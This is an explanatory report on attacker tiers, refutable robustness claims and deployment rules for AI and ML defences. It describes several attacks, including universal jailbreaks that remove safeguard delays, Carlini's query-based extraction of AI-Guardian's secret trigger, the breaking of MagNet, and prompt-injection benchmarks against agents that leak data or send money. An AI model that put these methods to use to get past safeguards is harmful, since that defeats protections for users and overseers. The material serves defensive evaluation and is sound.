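For the small-business ransomware scenario, nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how AI would change each factor. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. They discussed their answers and estimated again.

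The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success. Murray and colleagues note that this could be partly because a probability can't exceed 1. The disagreement is still a problem for anyone setting weights, because the weights depend on the quantities.

The researchers also had a language model simulate the experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Such errors compound when the factors are multiplied. If three quantities are each 70% too low, their product is 37 times too low. In this scenario, the human and simulated experts' estimates of the total increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

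The mean of a very uneven distribution is also easy to get wrong. If there is a 90% chance of 10 attackers and a 10% chance of 1,000, the expected number is 109, but someone who ignores the unlikely case will say 10. In two of the nine scenarios, total risk came out lower when attackers had the best AI of 2025 than when they had no AI. The simulated experts thought AI tools could hinder attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the starting estimates, which lowered the mean.

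Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could see exactly where they disagree. They also warn that data more than a year old may be out of date. In February 2025, *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* reported that few threat actors had adopted AI. By May 2026, Google was describing several state-linked groups that used it, so a weight based on the earlier evidence would have needed revising within about a year.

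### When one expert's tool serves many attackers

Weights can also become inaccurate because attackers share their methods. When tier 1 attackers copy a published tool, their success rate changes even though their share of attempts stays the same.

Suppose someone with the moderation filter's weights publishes a program that succeeds 95% of the time against A or 60% against B, whoever runs it. Once about 16% of tier 1 attackers use it, A lets through more images than B. Their attempts and the original tier 4 attempts together make up about 13% of all attempts, which matches the earlier threshold. The company should therefore compare that threshold with the share of attempts that have white-box strength, whoever makes them. In this example, nearly all of those attempts come from people who don't have the weights.

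Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, include this kind of sharing in a model of the harm that novices could do with a hosted AI assistant. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and count an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. Expected annual harm is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

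where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage per success, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long novices are willing to keep trying. A red team measures how long it takes to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and the model adds this time to what the novice would need anyway.

As an invented example, suppose a novice needs answers to 60 requests, makes two a day, and then has a 10% chance of causing $1 million of damage. Getting the answers takes 30 days without safeguards, or 70 if evading the safeguards adds 40 days. If half of novices would persist for 30 days but only a fifth for 70, then 100 attempts a year would cause expected damage of $5 million without safeguards and $2 million with them.

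If someone then posts a universal jailbreak, novices no longer need the extra 40 days, and the expected damage returns to $5 million. The person who found the jailbreak may have meant no harm. In a simulation with example values, Clymer and colleagues found that risk took three months to cross the developer's limit after such a release, because novices still needed time to finish their attempts. A developer who reacted within a month would be in time. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that reacting after the release wouldn't work for harms that need only a few requests.

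The model uses a fixed number of attempts per year, even after the jailbreak is public. In the example, if an easy jailbreak tempted another 100 people to try, expected damage would be $10 million, twice the figure for the original 100 attempts with no safeguards. Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false but that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. They also treat attempts as independent, which is doubtful when everyone relies on the same jailbreak. Dependence between attempts doesn't change the average damage, but it makes very bad years more likely.

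### Attackers who respond to the defence

Attackers may also change their methods in response to a defence they can see. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) explains that the probability of an attack therefore has to depend on the defender's choice. Multiplying a fixed probability by a loss can be good enough in engineering, because hazards such as storms don't respond to defences.

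Game theory deals with this by working out each side's best response to the other, but it usually assumes that the defender knows the attacker's aims and beliefs. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, consider this unrealistic in security, where both sides hide information. They recommend adversarial risk analysis, which, according to *Insider threat modeling* (2019), researchers had already applied to piracy and counter-terrorism. The defender works through four steps:

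1. For each possible defence, list the attacker's options and what the attacker would expect to gain from each.
2. Since the attacker's gains and beliefs are unknown, describe them with probability distributions.
3. Draw many imaginary attackers from those distributions and find the best option for each. The share who choose attack a when the defence is d is written p(a | d).
4. Use these shares to calculate the expected loss for each defence, and choose the defence with the lowest.

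The shares in step 3 are risk weights, but there is a separate set for each defence.

For the moderation filter, suppose outsiders can either use shared tricks for free or probe the filter with queries (tier 2), which costs them $2 of effort per image. They know how often each method works. The company doesn't know how much they value getting an image through, so it assumes the values are spread evenly between $0 and $50. With model A, probing raises an outsider's chance of success from 2% to 10%, so it is worthwhile for anyone who values success at more than $2/0.08 = $25. With model B, the threshold is about $29. The last column shows the results if the company patches B against the shared tricks, reducing their success rate from 8% to 1%.

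| | Model A | Model B | Model B, patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with shared tricks | 2% | 8% | 1% |
| Success with probing | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| Share of outsiders who probe | 50% | 43% | 71% |
| Average success rate of outsiders | 6% | 11% | 11% |

The patch leaves outsiders' success rate at 11%, because it makes shared tricks nearly useless but leads more people to start probing. If the company kept B's old weights, it would expect the rate to fall to 7%. The drop in the usefulness of shared tricks and the rise in probing cancel exactly only because the values outsiders place on success are evenly spread. If every outsider valued success at $20, nobody would probe before the patch and everybody would afterwards, so the patch would raise the success rate from 8% to 15%.

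The example also assumes that outsiders know how well the filter works. Rios Insua and colleagues distinguish three kinds of attacker. A white-box attacker sees the defence before choosing an attack. A grey-box attacker sees it too, but lacks some private information, such as the model's parameters. A black-box attacker chooses without seeing the defence, so the defender needs to estimate what the attacker expects, which may depend on what the attacker thinks the defender expects, and so on. Rios Insua and colleagues suggest that the defender stop this chain of estimates when they have no more information, and use a deliberately vague distribution for the last one.

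The distributions in step 2 may be no easier to justify than fixed weights, and in the example they determine whether the patch helps or does harm. But the calculation also shows which other measures are worth considering. If the company made new accounts harder to open, so that probing cost $5 per image instead of $2, nobody would probe the unpatched model B and outsiders' success rate would fall from 11% to 8%. Adding the patch would lower it to 5%.

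## Writing a tiered claim that a test could refute

The company with the moderation filter can now give a success rate, an amount of effort and an expected loss for each tier. It still has to tell customers what the numbers mean, and careless wording can turn a good test result into a claim that no later test could contradict. A claim is refutable if a stated observation would show it false.

### What observation can show

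Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, starts from the premise that a successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but nothing shows that a system is secure. Security concerns the future, and a system that has survived ten years may fail tomorrow.

If a protective measure is sufficient, every system with it is secure, so one successful attack on such a system refutes the claim of sufficiency. The claim that a measure is necessary means that every system without it is insecure. Refuting that would take a secure system that lacks the measure, and nobody can show that any system is secure. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't refute the claim that such passwords are insecure. Adding a time limit to the claim would make it refutable.

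| Claim | What would refute it | Can anyone observe this? |
|---|---|---|
| Every system with X is secure | A successful attack on a system with X | Yes |
| Every system without X is insecure | A system without X that will never fail | No |
| Every system without X will fail within a year | A system without X that survives the year | Yes |

Mathematical proofs have the same difficulty, because they rest on assumptions about what attackers can and cannot do. A successful attack will reveal that attackers can do something assumed to be impossible, but no observation will reveal that they can't do something assumed to be possible. An attacker tier contains both kinds of assumption. For Tier 3 of the moderation filter, the company assumes that attackers have the training data but not the weights. It would discover its mistake if someone attacked with stolen weights, but if no attacker had the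 training data, it could guard against such attackers for decades without finding out.

The weaker claim that a measure improves security is also hard to refute. If companies with and without the measure are harmed equally often, its supporters can say that it is a backup that hasn't been needed yet, that attackers currently have an easier route, or that the attack is too rare to show up in the figures. Any of these may be true. Herley proposes stating the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference, and giving up the claim if no difference appears. A well-defined attacker tier is such a condition. "A sufficiently motivated attacker" is not, because nobody can establish that an attacker who failed was motivated enough.

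### Applying the test to both sides

"The filter is safe against black-box attackers" is a claim that the filter is sufficient against one tier of attacker. A successful attack from that tier refutes it, provided the company defined the tier beforehand and said what success rate counts as safe.

"Only white-box robustness is worth having" is a claim of necessity. It implies that a system without white-box robustness is insecure, and no record of surviving weaker attackers could refute that. If the claim is wrong, companies that believe it will keep giving up ordinary accuracy without learning that they didn't need to. Herley describes a similar build-up of requirements for passwords. Someone who followed the advice to use a different strong password for each of 100 accounts would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 digits of pi.

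Researchers who insist on white-box tests can reply that they are setting a rule for testing, not making a claim about the world. Carlini (2019), for example, broke a detector with an attack that wasn't designed to evade it, and wrote that future defences "should not argue security only under this threat model". A rule is neither true nor false, so the criticism that a claim is unfalsifiable doesn't apply to it. But Herley argues that people who relabel their requirements as recommendations or best practice are then making no claim at all, and so have not justified the measure.

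The reply is still fair because the rule rests on a refutable prediction, that defences which have passed only static tests usually fail once someone adapts an attack to them. This has held up from the defences of 2018 to the twelve in *The Attacker Moves Second*. It is a reason to use adaptive attacks in every tier, but not to report only the white-box tier. Reporting only that tier would require a different prediction, that defences which fail white-box tests soon fail against weaker attackers too. Mahmood and colleagues found the second pattern to be common but not universal, and PubDef is a counterexample for attackers who can only transfer attacks from public models.

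A white-box claim has the advantage of being easier to refute than a tiered one. If a company says that its classifier withstands any change of up to 8 colour steps on 47% of images, an attack that reduces that share to 30% refutes the claim, whatever the attacker knew and however long the attack took. After a successful attack on a tiered claim, the company can dispute whether the attack met each of the claim's conditions.

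Predictions of failure can be just as hard to refute. NIST describes a mathematical proof by Vassilev which implies that some prompt will always get an AI system to disregard its rules, and "it's just a matter of finding it". This prediction sets no limit on the search, so it would be consistent even with a system that resisted every attacker for fifty years. A buyer therefore can't use it to judge whether attackers with 1,000 queries would succeed.

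### How a tiered claim becomes irrefutable

**Moving the attacker to another tier.** In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot give the example "no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge". Nobody can refute this, because any Scotsman who does so can be declared not a true one. Similarly, if someone gets banned images past the moderation filter with 600 queries, the company could reply that anyone who managed this must have had inside information, and so was never in tier 2.

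Such a reply is sometimes correct. An attacker who sent 5,000 queries was outside tier 2, so the attack does not refute the claim about tier 2. To show this, the company needs a test for tier membership that it published before the attack, and evidence that the attacker failed it.

A test can't refute a robustness claim that leaves out the attacker's budget. "The filter withstands query attacks" may be true for 10 queries and false for 1,000. If the claim doesn't state a number, the company can answer every successful attack by saying it meant fewer queries. The same applies to the number of accounts, the tries per image and the computation on the attacker's own machines.

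A claim that relies on an untested secret is hard to refute, because the designer can dismiss anyone who recovers the secret as having broken the rules. Many ciphers also depend on a secret key, but their designers say how many keys are possible and expect other people to try to recover one.

A claim about how likely an attack is will be hard to refute if it gives no period or there is no data to check it against. "White-box attacks on the filter are very unlikely" could be true whether there are no such attacks this year or three. Saying that they make up 0.5% of attempts is not much better if the company can't tell which attempts are white-box.

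The company could instead forecast something it can count. In the earlier example, model A was expected to let through 4,900 banned images a year. If the filter accepts 10 million uploads a year, a random sample of 20,000 accepted images should contain about 10 banned ones. Finding 20 or more would be strong evidence against the forecast, since this would happen less than 1% of the time if the forecast were right. The company would probably have misjudged the number of attempts, the mix of attackers or the success rates, but the audit wouldn't show which.

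### MagNet

MagNet passes each image through an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce ordinary images. This tends to remove adversarial changes. MagNet also has detectors that reject suspicious images. Meng and Chen accepted that a white-box attacker could defeat it. To defend against a grey-box attacker, who lacks only the defence's trained parameters, they used an idea from cryptography and had MagNet pick at random from eight trained autoencoders, so that an attacker who couldn't predict the choice would need to fool all eight.

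Their test used CIFAR-10 images altered to fool one of MagNet's eight autoencoders. Accuracy was about 0% when MagNet used that autoencoder and over 90% when it used any other. When MagNet chose at random, accuracy was about 81%, as expected from a one-in-eight chance of a match. The result therefore describes an attacker who targets one autoencoder without knowing which one MagNet will pick. Meng and Chen reported no attack on several autoencoders at once, although by their own reasoning a grey-box attacker would try that. They also removed the detectors because the attack they used couldn't handle them.

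Carlini and Wagner (2017) supplied the missing attack in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, altered images to fool all of them together, and tried the images on a MagNet with different autoencoders and its detectors switched on. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on handwritten digits and 100% on CIFAR-10. The changes to the images had to be about 37% larger for the digits and 50% larger for CIFAR-10 than those needed to fool an undefended classifier.

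This refuted the grey-box claim. Carlini and Wagner used only what the tier allowed, which anyone could check because Meng and Chen had defined the tier clearly. Meng and Chen had also written that they couldn't rule out overly weak attacks as the reason for their good results. Carlini and Wagner recommended that researchers who make grey-box claims attack a copy of the specific defence, but did not conclude that researchers should stop making such claims.

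The claim about weaker attackers was instead narrowed from everything such an attacker could do to particular attacks. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports successful attacks by someone completely unaware of MagNet, the attacker that Meng and Chen called black-box. MagNet still stopped an earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner in that setting.

### AI-Guardian

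*AI-Guardian* (Zhu, Zhang and Chen, 2023) defends a classifier by planting a backdoor in it. Before classifying an image, the server covers part of it with a secret pattern, the trigger. The model has learned to give scrambled labels when the trigger is present, and the server unscrambles them. An adversarial example made without the trigger usually stops working once the server adds it. Zhu and colleagues reported that the defense reduced the attack success rate from 97.3% to 3.2% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.9%.

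Zhu and colleagues also said in their conference paper that the server stores and applies the trigger, so "attackers need to hack the server to obtain it" (quoted in Carlini, 2023, *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*). On a poster about the work, they listed the need to keep triggers secure as a limitation. They added that existing methods for detecting backdoors and inverting models could not recover the trigger.

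Carlini disagreed about the access needed. The attacker in his study has the base model and its gradients, but not the trigger or the scrambling. This attacker can also send images to the protected classifier and see its scores for every label. Carlini described this as the threat model of the original paper, and recovered the secret in three steps:

1. **Find the pixels that the trigger covers.** Send a blank image, then one image for each pixel with only that pixel changed. If the scores stay the same, the trigger covers that pixel. For digits of 28 × 28 pixels, this takes 785 queries.
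2. **Find the scrambling.** For each label, see which other label the base model switches to most easily when someone alters the image. This is the label that the scrambling pairs it with. This step sends no queries to the protected classifier.
3. **Find the pattern.** Adjust a guess until the base model, with the guessed trigger added, reproduces the scores that the protected classifier gave. The answers from the first step are enough, so this needs no further queries.

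Carlini tested each step on 100 models and recovered the secret perfectly every time. On the models that Zhu and colleagues released, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% and produced the attacker's chosen label 92% of the time. GPT-4 wrote all the attack code under Carlini's direction.

The attack therefore refuted both the claim that an attacker must hack the server and the claim of robustness against an attacker who has the base model and sees the scores. Carlini says that Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that the attack fools their defence. They could still make a narrower claim about a service that returns only labels, because changing one pixel rarely changes the label, so the attack's first step would no longer work as described. This new claim would need its own test. Carlini also mentions, without giving figures, another attack that used no queries and worked well, though less well than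 the published one.

The poster's statement is harder to refute because it concerns only existing methods, and Carlini's method was new. A reader could easily take it to mean that the trigger was safe, when it meant only that certain earlier methods had failed.

A better evaluation would have found the problem. Carlini and colleagues had advised in 2019 that anyone whose defence relies on a secret should show that an attacker can't extract it with queries. Carlini found no such attempt in the AI-Guardian paper. The paper also didn't define the set of possible triggers, so nobody could calculate how hard one would be to guess. Some of its results also showed that the attacks it tested were faulty. These attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time even when they could change each pixel by twice the full range from black to white, which is enough to replace the image with a picture of something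 else.

### A template, and two claims for the moderation filter

In an interview, IEEE's *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), Herley advises people to describe the evidence that would convince them that they were wrong. A bad claim for the moderation filter makes this impossible:

> Our filter is robust against realistic black-box attacks. Bypasses are very unlikely and would require insider knowledge.

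The company could call any successful attack unrealistic, or call the attacker an insider. "Very unlikely" has no period, and "robust" has no number. A better claim fills in every row of this table, which uses invented figures:

| Part of the claim | Claim for the moderation filter |
|---|---|
| System | Version 4.1, with the settings in use on 1 December 2026 |
| Tier | Tier 2: no unpublished information about the filter |
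| Budget | 1,000 decisions per image across all accounts, carrying nothing over from one image to the next, and 10 hours on one graphics processor per image |
| Data | Banned images drawn at random from those the filter blocked in November 2026 |
| Judge of success | The filter answers "allowed", and at least two of three independent reviewers can still recognise the banned content |
| Maximum success rate | 13% of images, the upper 95% confidence bound from a test that broke 40 of 400 |
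| Expiry date | 31 May 2027, or the next change to the filter if that comes first |
| Refuting observation | An attack within the tier and budget that breaks at least 64 of 400 newly drawn images, then does so again on another 400 |

The budget rules out using information from the first image to attack the second, because the attack would then effectively have more than 1,000 decisions.

The judge is fairly easy to specify for banned images, but harder to specify for a language model. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the problems studied in language model research are less clearly defined than those in earlier work. A claim about jailbreaks should include the grading instructions and the number of grades that a person checked.

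The 13% limit comes from the sample size. If the company's attacks broke more than about 13% of all such images, there would be less than a 5% chance of their breaking 40 or fewer in a sample of 400. If they had broken none of the 400, the rule of three would have given a limit of 0.75%.

This calculation allows for chance in which images were sampled, but not for attacks that nobody tried. The claim "No tier 2 attack breaks more than 13%" therefore goes beyond the evidence, and a better attack could refute it. The statement "Our attacks broke 40 of 400 images" will remain true whatever happens to the filter later. The company should publish both and make clear which one it measured.

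The threshold of 64 also allows for luck. An attack with a true success rate of 13% would break 64 or more of 400 images less than 5% of the time. But the claim still requires a second sample, because if 20 teams each tried an attack of that strength, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one reached 64.

One banned image that gets through does not refute a limit of 13%. If a single success would do serious harm, the company needs a stricter claim that one success would refute, for example that no tier 1 attacker will get any of 50 named images through before the expiry date.

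An expiry date stops the company from quoting an old result for years, but it could also let the company drop an embarrassing claim, so the company should keep expired and refuted claims on its website. If it patches the filter after a successful attack, it can make a new claim about the patched version, but the old claim remains refuted.

The claim also needs a way to settle disputes about which tier an attack belongs to. An independent laboratory can check the budget by rerunning the attacker's program on a new account with a limit of 1,000 decisions per image, but this doesn't show whether the attacker used inside information to write the program. The claim could require the company to identify the unpublished information that the attack used, and count the attack if the company can't. This puts the burden of proof on the company, much as a component gets no credit under Breier and Hou's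 rule for resistance that nobody has demonstrated.

### Bounties and outside testing

A refutable claim means little if nobody tries to refute it. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues observed that leading AI developers relied on layers of safeguards whose security was unclear because few researchers had evaluated or attacked them. They built an open-source version and attacked it. Anyone can test such a copy, but breaking it refutes a claim about a commercial system only if the attack also works on that system.

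*Status Report on the First Round of the Development* describes a case from NIST's contest to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard. The designers of one candidate, DFC, had proved that it resisted some kinds of attack under a particular mathematical model. Other researchers then found attacks outside that model that worked on similar designs, including reduced versions of DFC. The designers replied that provable security "is not a panacea outside its domain of applicability", though they maintained that it added some protection. The proof was still correct, but it supported a narrower claim than "provable security" might suggest.

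A company can invite such tests by offering a bounty, a payment to anyone who produces the refuting observation. The terms can repeat the template. An unclaimed bounty is evidence of security only if capable people had a reason to try for it. Suppose an attempt takes an expert six hours at $200 an hour and has a 5% chance of success. The bounty has to be at least $24,000 for the expert to break even on average, so an unclaimed bounty of $1,000 would show very little. A larger one would also show little if criminals were offering more for the same attack.

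Paying testers by the hour avoids this problem because they earn the same whether or not they succeed, but a company can usually afford only a few. A bounty can attract hundreds of people with different ideas. In either case, the company should publish how many people tried, how long they spent and how close they came.

Bounty terms can also protect a claim from refutation. A company might exclude the methods most likely to work, decide for itself whether an attack counts, or pay only people who agree to keep quiet. Requiring silence is especially misleading, because readers would see an unrefuted claim after the company had paid someone for refuting it. An independent judge and a right to publish after a fixed period, such as 90 days, would prevent this while giving the company time to fix the filter.

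## Using a tiered report to decide on deployment

The same tiered report can support opposite deployment decisions. In the moderation filter example, model A had the lower expected loss, but model B did better against attackers who had the weights. A company therefore needs a rule for deciding whether to deploy, preferably one it chose before seeing the results.

Under a pass-mark rule, the company sets a maximum attack success rate for each tier up to a stated one, and deploys only if the system meets every limit. Biometric certification works this way, as does the Minimal Standard of Timm and colleagues. The company doesn't have to estimate how common each attacker is, and buyers can compare products that passed the same test. But the rule sets no limit for attackers above the stated tier, so it suits cases where the company can put the harm right afterwards.

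Under an expected-loss rule, the company picks the option with the lowest total cost, counting losses to attackers, running costs and errors that affect ordinary users. The rule suits small, frequent losses because the company can count them and correct its estimates.

Under a cap rule, the company limits the chance that even one attack succeeds within a given period, assuming the strongest attacker it can't rule out. This rule suits harm the company could not survive or undo, for which expected loss is a poor guide. For example, a thousand $1,000 losses a year and a 1% yearly chance of losing $100 million both have an expected cost of $1 million a year, but a company worth $20 million could survive the small losses and not the large one.

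One product may need all three rules. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to handle its e-mail, and attackers plant instructions in the messages.

| What the agent may do | Harm from a successful attack | Can the company undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort messages into folders | Misplaced messages | Yes | Pass mark |
| Issue refunds of up to $100 | At most $100 each time | Rarely, but it can afford the loss | Expected loss |
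| Pay any amount to any account | Possibly bankruptcy | No | Cap |

Suppose strong attackers make 100 attempts a year at the last of these, and the company accepts at most a 1% chance a year that any of them works. The chance of at least one success can't exceed the sum of the chances for each attempt, so a success rate of 0.01% per attempt would be low enough, even if the attempts aren't independent. By the rule of three, showing a rate that low would take about 30,000 test attempts without a success, and the result would cover only the kinds of attack tested. It would be much easier to have a person approve every payment to a new account. A cap rule will often lead to a restriction like this on the system, because no practical test could show that the system is safe enough without it.

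The decision also depends on whether the company can reverse the deployment. A provider can withdraw a hosted model or patch its filters, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats, although that part of the report concerns misaligned models rather than attackers.

All three rules also depend on using the right row of the report. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* discusses a published attack on software that looks for hospital staff opening patient records improperly. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who opens other records as cover for the target record. With a week's full access log, the attack succeeded 77% of the time for the target record and 100% for the cover records. With partial knowledge, which meant about 30% of the log, or some 24,700 entries, the figures were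 70% and 25%. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe only about 140 entries in a week. A hospital that based its decision on the 70% would therefore be planning for an insider with about 177 times as much information as a typical doctor.

### How success grows with the number of attempts

Some developers now publish attack success rates for AI agents by number of attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) includes a prompt injection benchmark that Gray Swan built with government institutes and developers. Its 37 scenarios include attempts to make an agent leak private data, destroy files or send money. Gray Swan collected the attacks from public contests and kept 1,804 that worked on several models.

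If each attempt had the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The table compares this formula with published results. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, and those for Mythos Preview come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on that model's system card.

| Model and test | Success in 1 attempt | Success in k attempts | Formula's prediction |
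|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.1% | 1.0% (k = 15) | 1.5% |
| Opus 5, same benchmark | 0.4% | 4.8% (k = 15) | 5.8% |
| Fable 5, same benchmark | 0.6% | 6.5% (k = 15) | 8.6% |
| Mythos Preview, ART benchmark | 0.6% | 4.8% (k = 100) | 45% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer's graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% (k = 200) | Over 99.99% |

Rounding explains the gap for Fable 5.1. The attacks succeeded in 5 of 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, and at that rate the formula gives 1.0%. For Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, the formula is badly wrong. It predicts that an attacker would break Opus 4.6 within 10 attempts in 86% of cases, a higher rate than attackers achieved in 200 attempts.

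The main reason is probably that some scenarios are much harder to break than others. If scenario i has success rate pᵢ, the share broken after k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ over all scenarios. This is never more than the formula gives for the average rate. Suppose half the scenarios have a success rate of 2% and the other half are unbreakable. The average rate is 1%, so the formula predicts that 63% will be broken after 100 attempts, but the true figure is 43%, and more attempts can't raise it above 50%.

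The formula's estimate can also be far too low for an attacker who learns from each failure. The attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark are fixed, so the 1.0% figure doesn't cover that attacker. Anthropic runs separate tests in which the attacker refines attacks against the test scenarios themselves. It says these tests deliberately favor the attacker, since real attackers usually can't see the deployment they are targeting and risk detection with every attempt.

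The choice of models also limits the comparison. Contest entrants often tailor their attacks to the model they are attacking, so models from the contests tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark. Anthropic therefore reports only models that the contests did not target. This makes the comparison fairer, but nobody designed the benchmark's attacks for Fable 5.1, so the 1.0% belongs in a tiered report's row for transfer attacks.

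Whether outcomes are independent also matters when one attack reaches many targets. Suppose an attacker sends the same e-mail to 1,000 companies that use the same agent, and such e-mails work 0.1% of the time on average. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker will typically compromise none, one or two companies. If instead one e-mail in 1,000 works on every copy of the agent and the rest never work, the attacker will usually compromise none but occasionally all 1,000. The average is one company in both cases. An insurer covering all the companies would need to know which case applies, and it can't tell from the success rate alone.

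A buyer should also look at results for each use of the model. Attackers given 15 attempts had a success rate against Fable 5.1 of 4.1% when the agent operated a graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when it used other software tools. The contrast was greater for Opus 4.6, where attackers never succeeded in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment but eventually broke most of the graphical scenarios. A company that needs only coding help could reasonably accept a model that it would reject for operating a computer.

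Added safeguards reduced a persistent attacker's success rate against Opus 4.6 from 78.6% to 57.1% of scenarios. These percentages would be consistent with 11 and then 8 of 14 scenarios, in which case the improvement is a difference of three scenarios. The safeguards could still be worth adding under an expected-loss rule, but a success rate above 50% would exceed any sensible cap.

### From red-team effort to expected harm

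Measuring success by number of attempts doesn't show how many people would make that many. Clymer and colleagues try to estimate this for chatbot misuse in their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their hypothetical developer wants to show that an AI assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise expected harm above a threshold.

The developer first has experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Members of a red team then try to get the model to answer them. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). For each red team member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading the safeguards.

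The developer measures the effect of account bans separately, because constantly banning the red team would waste its time and make the results erratic. Testers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when they would have lost one and adds time to their score. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If a tester would have lost four accounts and each takes three days to replace, the developer adds 12 days.

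The results become a delay for real attackers. Let Q be the number of requests a novice makes per day without safeguards, and E(r) the time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests. Clymer and colleagues assume that

chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards = chance of success after r/Q days without them

The novice makes the same progress, but later. In the earlier hypothetical example, evading the safeguards for 60 requests took 40 days, and this delay cut expected damage from $5 million a year to $2 million.

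The developer then subtracts the harm that novices would do if the assistant did not exist. If that is $0.5 million, the assistant adds $1.5 million, and this is the figure to compare with the threshold. (The published formula for harm without the assistant seems to contain a slip. It uses the success rates of novices who have an assistant with no safeguards, which would make the added harm zero or negative.)

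If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer may release the assistant, but the red team keeps working, searching the internet and black markets for new jailbreaks as a novice might. If the estimate is rising towards the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

Much of the argument, including the claim that the test requests are representative, depends on expert judgement. The argument also requires red-team members to be more skilled than the average novice, to have at least the same resources, and to be paid well for succeeding. Clymer and colleagues rule out testers who own shares in the developer, since they would have a reason to fail.

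The most important assumption, however, is that causing large-scale harm takes many requests over a long time. In the example, the novice made two requests a day, and evading the safeguards added two-thirds of a day per request. If a different kind of harm needed only three requests, and the evasion time scaled in proportion, the safeguards would lengthen the work from a day and a half to three and a half days. Few determined people would give up over two extra days. This effort would not qualify as an attempt in the model, because it takes less than two weeks. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem.

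The safety case also covers only one tier, because it assumes that the assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices. A developer whose model would also help experts would need a separate argument. And because the threshold applies to expected harm, a model with a very small chance of causing an enormous disaster could still pass. A developer who wanted a cap rule would have to add a limit on the chance of any disaster.

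UK AISI, some of whose staff co-wrote the safety case, says the case's main contribution is linking red-team results to a quantitative risk model. Clymer and colleagues call their version of this model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They argue that it is usually better than no model, but that very cautious parameter values could cause false alarms and burden developers needlessly.

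### What frameworks and rules ask about attackers

Developers' safety frameworks already describe attackers by skill, but mostly to judge how much a model could help them, not how hard its safeguards are to evade. Anthropic's framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare expertise that limits the development of new ones. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards, and in September Anthropic judged that it had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic was not certain of this, and it gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

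A threshold like this works as a decision rule only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that the next model, Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2, but complained that such judgements are "ultimately" a matter of "vibes". Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides, and Mowshowitz wanted to know what higher number would have met the threshold. The complaint seems fair, because without such a number the developer can raise the threshold a little with each model, even unintentionally.

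The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to help show compliance with the AI Act, comes closer to requiring attacker tiers. For the most capable models, signatories agree to test with methods that match what realistic misusers could do, and to make their safeguards robust enough against jailbreaking. They also state which kinds of attacker their security measures should prevent from accessing the model weights. But the code doesn't require a separate success rate for each kind of attacker, and it sets no maximum rate or number of attempts, so two developers could both follow it and publish results that can't be compared.

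The US has no such requirement yet under the voluntary accord that AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

### Have graded results improved decisions?

So far, grading attackers has most clearly affected who gets access. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The public got Fable 5, which passed requests on some dangerous topics to a weaker model, while a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the 5.2 models in November and described programmes through which more organisations can apply for the less restricted version (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Vetting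 reduces the number of attackers rather than their success rate, so it would lower an estimate of expected loss but not a worst-case figure. Anthropic based the split on how dangerous different uses are and who the users are, so it isn't evidence that a table of success rates changed the release.

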